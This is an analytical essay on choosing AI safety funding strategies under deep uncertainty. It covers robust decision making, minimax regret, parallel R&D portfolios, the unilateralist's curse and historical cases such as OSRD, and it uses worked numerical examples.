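Averaging models is sometimes not enough. Several of the climate models available for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected faster warming than other evidence supported, so the panel adjusted its projections using observed warming and other evidence instead of relying on the models' plain average.

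Analysts can also disagree widely when they all have the same data. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts one dataset and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Compared with the odds for lighter-skinned players, the teams' estimates for darker-skinned players ranged from 11% lower to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their expertise nor other teams' ratings of their methods explained the differences in their estimates.

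A reader who saw only one team's result would have seen its error bars but not the much wider spread between teams. Funders are often in this position with quantitative models of AI, because usually only one group has analysed a given question. A second team that worked from the same evidence, without seeing the first team's equations, would reveal some of the missing uncertainty. However, the 29 teams all used the same dataset, so if it recorded players' skin tones wrongly, the median of their results would reflect that error.

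### An assumption that every member shares

The AI forecasts of November 2026 had a similar weakness. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues used five simple models and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Most of the dates fell in 2027. But one of the simple models was a reduced version of the AI Futures Model, and others extrapolated trends in self-reported figures from Anthropic or AI users. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other people who reconsidered their forecasts in response to the same assessment, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A mistake in the assessment would affect all of their revisions, so the revisions are not separate evidence.

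In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) gives an example from his own work. He and Cotra had each published calculations supporting the view that AI was causing most of Anthropic's acceleration. Both assumed that computing power for experiments was growing at its usual rate. He now thinks this unlikely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. A model by Greenblatt implies that if computing power for experiments had grown to twice its trend level, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

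Tadepalli also questions the AI Futures Model's broader assumption that going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is just another stage of AI research. People who expect superintelligence later often think this step requires data from other fields, which is slow to collect. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment provides no evidence on this question. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm view.

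Adding more models that make the same assumption about the step would make the average look more precise without testing the assumption. A forecaster can instead add a model that includes the bottleneck, or reserve some probability for the assumption being false. Suppose forecasts of 2%, 30% and 60% all rest on the assumption, and the forecaster thinks it has a 30% chance of being false, in which case the event would have a 5% chance. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the combined probability falls from 31%, the average of the three forecasts, to 0.7 × 31% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 23%. People who disagree about the assumption will probably disagree about the 30% and the 5% too.

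## How can one choose when the probabilities themselves are disputed?

Combining forecasts still requires someone to choose the weights, and a funder's advisers may disagree about them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) defines a situation as deeply uncertain if the experts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AI policy has all three problems, since people disagree about takeoff models, arrival dates and how much future generations count.

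People who would never agree on the probabilities may still agree on a strategy that does acceptably in most of the futures they consider. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to find such strategies. Analysts start with the strategies people are considering and test them in many simulated futures, whereas the usual approach is to settle the probabilities first and then choose the option with the highest expected value. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the goal as managing uncertainty through the choice of action, instead of relying on science to remove it.

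### The five steps

An early study, published by David Robalino and Lempert in 2000, is small enough to show how the method works. They examined whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon.

Analysts first work with the people who have to make the choice to list the goals, options and uncertainties, and choose a model that connects them. For example, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy, both together and neither, and judged them mainly by world economic output. Their model simulated producers choosing between energy technologies. It had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly producers learn from one another.

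Next, a computer runs every strategy in every future, where a "future" is one set of values for the inputs. Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to find 1,611 futures that were as varied as possible but still fitted the economic evidence. All of them reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

The third step is to find the conditions under which each strategy does badly. Robalino and Lempert measured this as regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best strategy for that future would have achieved. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and producers adopted new technology readily. Otherwise the tax and subsidy together did best.

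The analysts then compare the trade-offs. Robalino and Lempert found that adding the subsidy did little harm where the tax alone was better, but leaving it out did a lot of harm where the combination was better. They drew a chart with the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability of slow adoption on the other, and marked which policy had the higher expected output at each point. Readers could find their own probabilities on the chart and see which policy was better. Probabilities were still used, but only at the end, when everyone could see which disagreements affected the choice.

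Finally, the analysts revise the strategies, add futures in which they might fail, and repeat the test. The revised strategies usually adapt to events. In the carbon study, the tax returned to its starting level if economic growth fell too low, and the subsidy ended once the technology reached a target market share or missed it by a set date.

### Scenario discovery and triggers

Scenario discovery is a computer search for a short description of the conditions that make a strategy fail, which nobody can see at a glance when there are 30 uncertain inputs. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the range of one input. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures.

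The description has to be both simple and accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training programme fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. AI automates research before 2030 in 300 of the futures, including 180 of the failures. That condition covers 90% of the failures, but the programme succeeds in 40% of the futures that meet it. Adding a second condition, that the programme takes over a year to start, might leave 160 futures, including 150 failures. The programme then fails in 94% of the futures described, but the description covers only 75% of all failures.

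The US Bureau of Reclamation used robust decision making to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. As Marchau and colleagues' book describes, its analysts tested the system in 23,508 futures with different river flows, demand and operating rules. One main goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Using scenario discovery, the analysts found that this goal was at risk if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet (18.5 cubic kilometres) a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought.

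Planners can watch for conditions like these. An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, which signposts to monitor, and the triggers, meaning the signpost values at which a prepared action begins. In the Colorado simulations, a manager checks the levels of two reservoirs and the last five years of river flow every year. When they fall below set thresholds, the manager starts the next project on a list that includes conservation, water recycling and desalination. Evan Bloom, an analyst at RAND, later varied the thresholds:

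| Strategy | Futures in which it missed its goals |
|---|---|
| Current management | 54% |
| Adaptive plan, baseline triggers | 48% |
| Adaptive plan, aggressive triggers | 19% |
| Every project at once | 11% |

These percentages count simulated futures and are not probabilities. With more dry futures in the set, they would probably all have been higher.

Starting every project at once fails least often, but it has high regret if the river stays full and the money is wasted. Current management has high regret if the river runs low. The adaptive plans are more balanced, but they still build too little in some of the driest futures and too much in some of the wettest, because past flows are a poor guide to later ones. Bloom found no single best set of triggers. The choice depends on how dry a planner expects the future to be and how much cost they will accept to avoid a shortage. Planners still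 had to judge future river flow, though the method had narrowed their dispute to that question.

### A small case

Suppose a funder can pay for safety work that companies can use now, build the field by training researchers, or split the money between the two and review the split on a set date. This table shows invented payoffs, with the regret in brackets.

| Strategy | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Largest regret |
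|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work usable now | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | 1 (9) | 9 |
| Building the field | 1 (9) | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 9 |
| Split with a review date | 7 (3) | 5 (1) | 7 (3) | 3 |

The split is never the best choice in any one future, but it is never far behind. Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the split. Expected value can give the same answer or a different one:

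| Chance of short / medium / long timeline | Work usable now | Building the field | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.0 | 5.7 | **6.3** |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | **7.9** | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 2.5 | **8.3** | 6.6 |

A funder who thinks the three timelines are equally likely doesn't need the regret rule to choose the split, because the split also has the highest expected value. If the medium timeline has a 20% chance, this remains true as long as the chance of a short timeline is between 29% and 56%. Two advisers who put that chance at 35% and 50% therefore don't need to settle their disagreement before choosing the split. But an adviser who is confident in 70% has a good reason to object, since by their estimate the split's expected value is 1.3 points below that of the best option.

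The result also depends on the review. If the funder spent half the money on each kind of work without a review, and the payoffs averaged, the split would score 5.5, 5 and 5.5. The scores in the table therefore rest on the assumption that the review adds 1.5 points on both the short and the long timeline. If the review added nothing, perhaps because it came too late or nobody acted on it, the split would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 4.5, but its expected value with equal probabilities would fall to 5.3, below the 5.7 for building the field.

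### What the list leaves out

The answer can change with the list of futures. If the funder leaves out the long timeline, the largest regret is 2 for work usable now, 3 for the split and 9 for building the field, so the rule chooses work usable now. A funder who looked only at that result would think the choice was robust, because nothing in the analysis would show that a future was missing.

Changing the list of strategies can have a stranger effect. Suppose someone proposes a research institute that would achieve nothing on a short or medium timeline but be worth 18 on a long one.

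| Strategy | Largest regret without the institute | Largest regret with the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Work usable now | 9 | 17 |
| Building the field | 9 | **9** |
| Split with a review date | **3** | 11 |
| Institute | – | 10 |

After considering and rejecting the institute, the funder now prefers building the field to the split, although the payoffs of those two strategies haven't changed. The institute raised the best possible result on a long timeline, and the split falls further short of it than building the field does. Adding an option can't reverse a ranking by expected value, because a strategy's expected value doesn't depend on which other strategies are available. The institute's possible gain seems a poor reason to change the choice between the other two, because the funder has already decided not to pursue it. A defender of minimax regret could say that the institute shows how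 much is at stake on a long timeline.

### Comparisons with expected value

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) simulated a decision about how much pollution to add to a lake when nobody knows what level will cause a sudden and possibly permanent decline. They compared maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three versions of robust decision making, which chose similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. The funder's table shows why the number of options matters. Without the split, the two remaining strategies both have a maximum regret of 9, so there is no robust strategy.

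*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using 100 models of the climate and the economy assembled from published parts. The researchers worked out the best emissions path for each model and then tested every path in all 100 models. The path chosen by minimax regret ends net emissions in 2050. The path with the highest expected welfare, if all the models are treated as equally likely, does so nearly thirty years later. The researchers attribute the difference to lopsided regrets. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little.

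Regret aversion may explain less of the thirty-year difference than this suggests. Rennels and colleagues also picked the path with the lowest *average* regret, and it too ends net emissions in 2050. But the best possible result in each model is fixed, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare if both use the same scale and every model counts equally. In the funder's table, for instance, each strategy's expected value and average regret add up to 8.7 when the probabilities are equal. The two climate paths can therefore differ only because Rennels and colleagues chose one from a list of 100 and optimised the other separately, or because they measured regret on a different scale from welfare.

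### Do the probabilities come back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine the rule that Lempert and his colleagues tend to recommend, which philosophers call robust satisficing. The rule is to choose the strategy that performs acceptably across the widest range of futures, or of probabilities that fit the evidence. The argument for it is that the best strategy under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad find this intuitively appealing, but note that no one can know yet whether the method leads to better decisions, because it is too new and its effects take too long to appear.

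The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view in the case of climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but says decision makers should still use expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values".

An expected-value theorist can add that robust satisficing doesn't avoid probabilities either. To say that a strategy does well in *most* futures, someone has to count them, which gives each one a weight. Suppose the funder considers a result acceptable if its regret is 2 or less. With the original three futures, work usable now and building the field are each acceptable in two. If the funder then splits the short timeline into three futures, for arrival in 2027, 2028 and 2029, with the same payoffs in each, work usable now is acceptable in four futures out of five, and building the field in two out of five. The split in effect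 triples the weight on a short timeline, even though the funder has learned nothing about AI.

Counting sets of probabilities instead of futures has a similar problem. The table below covers every way of dividing 100% between the three timelines and gives the share in which each strategy passes a test.

| Test | Work usable now | Building the field | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the highest expected value | 25% | **43%** | 32% |
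| Has an expected value of at least 5 | 46% | 64% | **100%** |
| Has an expected value of at least 8 | 7% | **11%** | 0% |

The test in the top row is Starr's domain criterion, one of the rules that inspired robust satisficing. It favours building the field, whereas minimax regret and equal probabilities both favour the split. Savage pointed out that someone who is unsure which set of probabilities is right, but can say how likely each set is, can average them. A funder who treats every set as equally likely would give each timeline a probability of one third. By expected value, that funder should choose the split, even though building the field passes the test more often.

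Mogensen and Thorstad consider the possible reply that no single set of probabilities is correct and the evidence supports only the whole range. Weighting the sets would then not mean saying how likely each is to be right. But they note that Lempert and his colleagues often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply doesn't work at all for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

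Mogensen and Thorstad also compare choosing a strategy to holding an election in which each set of probabilities counts as a voter. If voters can name only their favourite, similar candidates split the vote. A carbon tax with 40% support can then beat two slightly different tax-and-subsidy plans that share the other 60%. This usually doesn't happen if voters can approve of several candidates. Mogensen and Thorstad take this as a reason to ask whether a strategy is good enough rather than whether it is best. They want "good enough" to be a fixed standard, whereas robust decision making often uses regret. With a fixed standard, adding the institute to the funder's list would leave the other scores unchanged. They argue that a fixed standard also suits catastrophes, because a climate disaster that kills everyone is no less catastrophic if nobody could have prevented it. The same could be said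 of extinction caused by AI.

But someone has to set the standard. In the table above, the split always meets a standard of 5 and never meets a standard of 8. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting methods need no such standard, and they regard this as the strongest objection to robust satisficing.

The objection about hidden probabilities succeeds against any rule that counts futures. It is weaker against minimax regret, which gives the same answer however many times the funder lists the short timeline, although someone still has to judge which extreme futures are plausible enough to include. Analysts can also run the simulations and scenario discovery without using a rule to make the final choice. Marchau and colleagues say practitioners often use these rules to study trade-offs instead of ranking strategies. This use is compatible with Broome's advice because it shows decision makers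 which probabilities are worth estimating carefully.

### How far the method has reached AI

Advocates of robust decision making have proposed simulating governments, AI companies and users, and testing AI policies in tens of thousands of futures. These remain proposals, and no published study appears to have taken an AI policy or a set of safety grants through all five steps. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) finds no systematic simulation of regulatory effects in any of the major frameworks for governing AI. The European Union based its AI Act on consultation, legal analysis and an impact assessment, without simulating how companies might adapt to it.

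RAND, where the method began, has so far mostly made qualitative arguments for robustness. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for using several models and seeking robust solutions in a period of rapid change. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can.

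The nearest thing to an application is part of Gan's work on dividing computing power between safety research and other uses. Gan examines what a regulator can commit to before anyone knows how safety research works, assigning no probabilities to the possible answers and choosing a fixed division by minimax regret. Committing early turns out to have little downside, unless safety research also makes AI more capable. In that case, learning more would change which divisions the regulator can accept. This applies the regret rule to AI policy, but all the futures come from variations on one model of takeoff, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if that model is wrong.

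In another RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come closer to an adaptive plan. They suggest that governments rethink plans based on long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They warn against making the response automatic. People tend to dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

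That warning is sensible, but it also weakens the case for adaptive plans. A simulated water manager always acts when the reservoir falls below the threshold. If a government argues about the threshold instead, the plan will do worse than the simulation predicts, just as the funder's split does worse if nobody acts on the review.

The triggers may also come too late. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks around May 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year if nobody slows development. A government that starts preparing when the trigger is reached could have only months to finish.

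### Worth doing on any timeline?

If some projects are worth funding whenever AI arrives, a funder could choose them without settling the dispute about dates. Coefficient Giving says most of its work fits this description, and some campaigners for a pause in AI development say the same of their demand. Titotal's call for robust plans has a similar aim. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing, "regardless of timeline beliefs", in technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track AI's progress and forums for international coordination.

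The claim is easy to satisfy if it means only that a project does some good on every timeline. All three of the funder's strategies do, since every payoff in the table is positive, yet the best choice among them still depends on the timeline. A funder with limited money needs to know whether a project beats the alternatives. If another cause would give 5 points for the same money, only the split matches or beats it on every timeline, and if the other cause would give 6, none of the three strategies does.

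Whether a project passes that stricter test can depend on which timelines the analyst considers. Sarma and colleagues define a robust investment as one that is valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technical approach, but they don't include arrival in 2027 or 2028. They acknowledge elsewhere that many of these preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines, and recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done fastest. A team that can already test AI systems may be worth funding on all of these timelines. A programme that needs four years to train such a team is not worth funding if AI automates AI research in 2027 and the chance to use the team's results ends soon afterwards.

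A campaign for a pause depends less on the exact date, because its supporters can make the same demand at any level of AI ability. But building public support and passing a law take time, and a pause that begins after a software intelligence explosion would achieve little. To show that such a campaign is robust, its supporters would need to estimate how long it takes to succeed and compare it with other uses of the money on each timeline, including the shortest.

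## In theory, when does one plan beat many independent attempts?

A funder who can't find one project that does well on every timeline can fund a portfolio of several different projects and expect many of them to fail. The alternative is a top-down plan, in which one body sets the goal and decides who does what. Much of the theory about this choice began in the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many rival aircraft and missiles to develop.

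### Starting several and dropping the losers

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that starting rival projects while the work is still cheap may be the most efficient way to develop a weapon. The case for doing so is strongest when the goal is a large advance, nobody can tell which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

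*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once, then finish a good one if there is one and drop the rest.

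| Prototypes tested at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90m | 58 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88m | 51 months |
| 3 | 78% | $91m | 46 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96m | 44 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper overall than building one. The second costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average in later work, because the Air Force is less likely to end up with only poor designs. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million, which makes three the best number of prototypes. If a prototype cost $20 million, even the second would not be worth building.

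Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of testing one design at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three prototypes, this costs only $80 million on average but takes 66 months. It is better if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer also calculated the returns from combining the two approaches by running several attempts at once in each of a series of rounds. For projects with a 1% chance of success each, two rounds were much more profitable than one, while a third and fourth added little.

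Parallel starts make sense only if early work reveals which projects are worth finishing. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, imagines a $100 million project that reveals nothing until all the money is spent. In that case, the funder might as well choose the option with the best estimate. If $15–20 million would narrow the uncertainty a lot, the funder should start several. Based on about fifty case studies, Klein thought that projects which reveal nothing until the end were rare. With jet engines, for example, it was usually fairly clear which would be good once developers had spent a third to a half of the money.

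### When the attempts fail together

Suppose a funder pays for ten approaches to a problem, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. Each approach has a 20% chance of working if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%.

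| What the approaches rest on | 10 approaches | 20 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 65% | 88% |
| Half on one assumption, half on another | 56% | 69% |
| All on the same assumption | 45% | 49% |

Twenty approaches that share one assumption do worse than ten split between two assumptions. A funder whose ten approaches all share an assumption would gain more from finding a different assumption for some of them than from doubling the budget.

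Putting the whole budget into one approach beats funding the ten independent ones if the extra money raises its chance of success above 65%. If the ten share an assumption, a chance above 45% is enough. But if the single approach rests on the same assumption, its overall chance can't exceed 50%, and the money would have to raise its chance of success if the assumption is true from 20% to more than 89%.

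*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) concludes that parallel research need not be wasteful unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversity. Returns increase if, for example, a team achieves almost nothing until it can afford one large experiment. The funder should also consider options between ten projects and one. For example, two independent approaches, each with half the money and a 45% chance of success, would give about a 70% chance of at least one success.

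### Why rivals choose similar projects

Teams that choose their own approaches won't necessarily choose different ones. Suppose two researchers compete for a prize. The usual approach has a 50% chance of working, and if both use it, they succeed or fail together. An unusual approach has an independent 30% chance of working. If both researchers succeed, each is equally likely to win the prize.

If both researchers use the usual approach, there is a 50% chance that somebody solves the problem, and each has a 25% chance of the prize. If one switches to the unusual approach, the chance of a solution rises to 65%, but that researcher's chance of the prize falls to 22.5%, while the rival's chance rises to 42.5%. Neither has a reason to switch, although everyone else would prefer that one of them did.

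Dasgupta and Maskin prove a more general version of this result and remark that academics work on projects that are "far too similar". They also find that competitors spend too much on research and often take too much risk, so they can't say whether competition produces too much research overall. A central funder could improve on the race by paying one team to try the unusual approach. The funder would have to know which approaches really differ, and the teams may understand that better.

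### Exploring and exploiting

The same conflict arises inside a single organisation. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploring (searching for and testing new possibilities) from exploiting (refining and using what already works). An organisation that only explores runs many experiments but gets little use out of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method. Organisations tend to drift towards exploiting because its rewards are more certain and come sooner, and because practice further improves the familiar method.

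March simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. Members gradually adopted the organisation's official view of each fact, while the organisation revised that view to match the members whose beliefs were more accurate, until everyone agreed. The final view was most accurate when the organisation learned quickly from its members but they adopted its view slowly, because it could learn only from people who disagreed with it. A mix of fast and slow adopters also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before everyone agreed, the fast adopters gained most of the benefit, so nobody had a personal reason to be slow.

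### Sharing less

*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that scientists can be more reliable as a group if they know less about each other's results, though they then learn more slowly. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An old drug works 50% of the time and a new one 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then learns from those results and from those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

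The new drug will cure fewer than half of 1,000 patients about 46% of the time. If every doctor sees the same unlucky results, they may all stop using the drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, some will probably keep using the drug long enough to get better results and pass them on.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, sharing less raised the chance of reaching the right answer by under two percentage points. At 52.5% the benefit disappeared, because a batch of 1,000 patients then gives a misleading result only about 5% of the time. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the group that shared everything was right in 99.12% of simulations and took 20 rounds on average, while the group that shared less was always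 right but took 1,977 rounds. The benefit is therefore substantial only for small groups that have little data and are comparing nearly equal options.

Changing the structure of the model can reverse the result. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a variant in which researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse. If they do this often enough, groups that share everything do better. The theory of portfolios therefore has the same robustness problem as the forecasts, since its recommendations can depend on settings that nobody has measured. Zollman (2025) now says in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

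A funder can protect an unlucky hypothesis without restricting communication by paying a few teams to keep testing it while it's unpopular and letting everybody see the results. This costs money, but it avoids the long delays in Zollman's model and doesn't require the funder to know which settings apply.

### What a plan adds

Some projects need parts that fit together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system has five parts and a team has an 80% chance of making any one of them work. With one team per part, the chance of a working system is 0.8^5, or 33%. A funder with twice the money could pay for two complete rival systems, which would give a 55% chance that at least one works. Or it could put two teams on each part and use whichever version works, which would raise the chance of a working system to 82%. But this second option is possible only if someone has decided in advance how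 the parts connect.

*Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* (Drezner and Simpson, 2017) discusses a similar division of work, in which the Air Force would develop a software architecture separately from the applications that run on it. The plan should leave the teams as much freedom as it can. Klein warned that tight specifications make ambitious development much harder, because a component may turn out far heavier or later than planned and force changes elsewhere. In almost all the outstanding programmes Klein studied, the developer began with only a loose definition of the system.

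A useful experiment can also cost more than any separate team has. If it costs $50 million, none of ten teams with $10 million each can run it alone.

A plan can prevent needless duplication too. Scherer compared research to throwing darts at a board with 100 cells. With 100 random throws, about 36 land in a cell that an earlier throw hit. A planner could cover the whole board with the same number of throws. Much of this duplication happens because teams don't know what others are doing, so a public register of projects might prevent some of it without anyone directing the work. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that uncertainty justifies some duplication but that competing firms may duplicate too much.

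Deadlines strengthen the case for central funding of several approaches at once. If the Air Force needs its fighter within 40 months, testing one prototype at a time gives a 40% chance of success, because there is no time to start again after a failure. Testing three at once gives a 78% chance. A company has little reason to pay for its rivals' prototypes, but the Air Force benefits whichever company succeeds.

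### When one actor can harm everyone

In all these examples, a failed attempt wastes only time and money. Some actions, such as publishing the design of a dangerous virus, harm everyone even if only one person takes them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people will take such actions too often if each acts on their own judgement. The person who acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, which is probably too high for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

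Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the action would do good. If any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody does is 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The table compares three ways of deciding, and also includes an action worth doing.

| | One person decides | Any of five can act | Majority of five decides |
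|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action (value −1) goes ahead | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| Good action (value +1) goes ahead | 84% | over 99.9% | 97% |

Having several independent funders therefore helps when the worst outcome is a wasted grant, because somebody will probably fund a good idea that the others reject, but it is dangerous when the worst outcome is a disaster for everyone. Majority voting does well in both rows, but only because the five people's errors are independent. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, voting helps little. If everyone must agree, there is a 58% chance that somebody blocks the good action.

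Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a higher estimate before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. They concede that such deference might not have improved history, because dissenters acting alone have often brought about progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither argument is based on a systematic count of cases. The case for deciding jointly is strongest when nobody can undo the action, since a mistaken decision not to act can usually be corrected later.

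### Plan, portfolio or both

A central body can also fund a planned portfolio of competing approaches without directing the work inside each one. Different stages of one programme may call for different arrangements. For example, independent teams might do the cheap early research, while a joint body decides whether to release a dangerous result.

| | Favours one plan | Favours independent attempts | Favours a planned portfolio |
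|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the best approach | Good, or impossible to improve without full commitment | Poor, and funders disagree about what is worth trying | Poor, but cheap early tests can improve it |
| Cost of a serious attempt | So high that the budget covers only one | Low enough for a single team | Too high for most teams, but the central body can afford several |
| Choices teams make when left alone | They repeat each other's work, and one approach is clearly enough | They try different approaches | They crowd into similar approaches or share an assumption |
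| Parts | Each part's design depends on all the others | Each attempt works on its own | Teams can work separately once somebody has set how the parts connect |
| Deadline | Short, with a known best approach | None | Short, with no known best approach |
| Harm from a mistaken attempt | Falls on everyone | Falls on the team and its funder | Falls on everyone only at a late stage, which a joint body can control |

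## What does the record of research funding show?

The evidence on central planning versus scattered teams comes from histories of large programmes, comparisons of scientists with different kinds of grant, and a few trials of how funders choose projects. Nobody has given similar problems to a central planner and to scattered teams and compared the results.

### Freedom to explore

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biologists for years at a time (five in the 1990s, seven now) and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects that reviewers have approved. March's distinction between exploring and exploiting suggests that the charity's scientists should have more great successes and more failures than those funded by the NIH.

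Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the appointed scientists. They estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number of papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Because their total output grew by a similar amount, these less-cited papers made up about the same share of their work as they would have without the appointment.

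The study supports funding independent attempts when nobody knows the best approach. But the institute may have spotted promise that doesn't appear in a career record, and it gave its scientists money and prestige as well as freedom. The comparison also doesn't show how either group would have done under a central plan.

### The wartime research office

In 1941 the United States set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to organise civilian science for war. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that it spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. OSRD scientists and military officers chose the problems together. The contracts stated each objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. They ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal promise to extend them if the work went well.

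OSRD organised its programmes in different ways:

| Programme | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Mostly one laboratory at MIT | Many working designs, improved step by step |
| Natural penicillin | Several companies, largely with their own money | 650 billion units a month by June 1945, enough for about 650,000 patients |
| Synthetic penicillin | Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture | No usable process during the war |
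| Malaria drugs | Many companies and universities, testing 14,000 compounds in animals | Chloroquine, which came too late for the war |

Radar was hard to divide because each component affected the others. Officials considered splitting up the MIT laboratory, which employed over 4,000 people at its peak, but decided that this would make it less efficient. Chemists could test malaria drugs separately, but they needed somebody to collect the results and pass them on. These choices fit the theory that a plan is most useful when the parts depend on one another. They don't prove it, because OSRD never ran a scattered radar programme for comparison.

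Simple models of parallel research also leave out the possibility that one attempt slows down another, even if the first fails. In the penicillin programme, companies reportedly hesitated to build factories for natural penicillin because a synthetic version might have made the factories worthless. The findings of the synthetic programme did later help chemists to develop new penicillins in the 1950s.

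Gross and Sampat caution that much of the history comes from people who ran OSRD and had their own views on science policy. OSRD also had advantages that few funders have. Its scientists had friends and relatives at the front, much of the basic science already existed, and the armed forces could test a device in the field and order its use.

### Several ways to make a bomb

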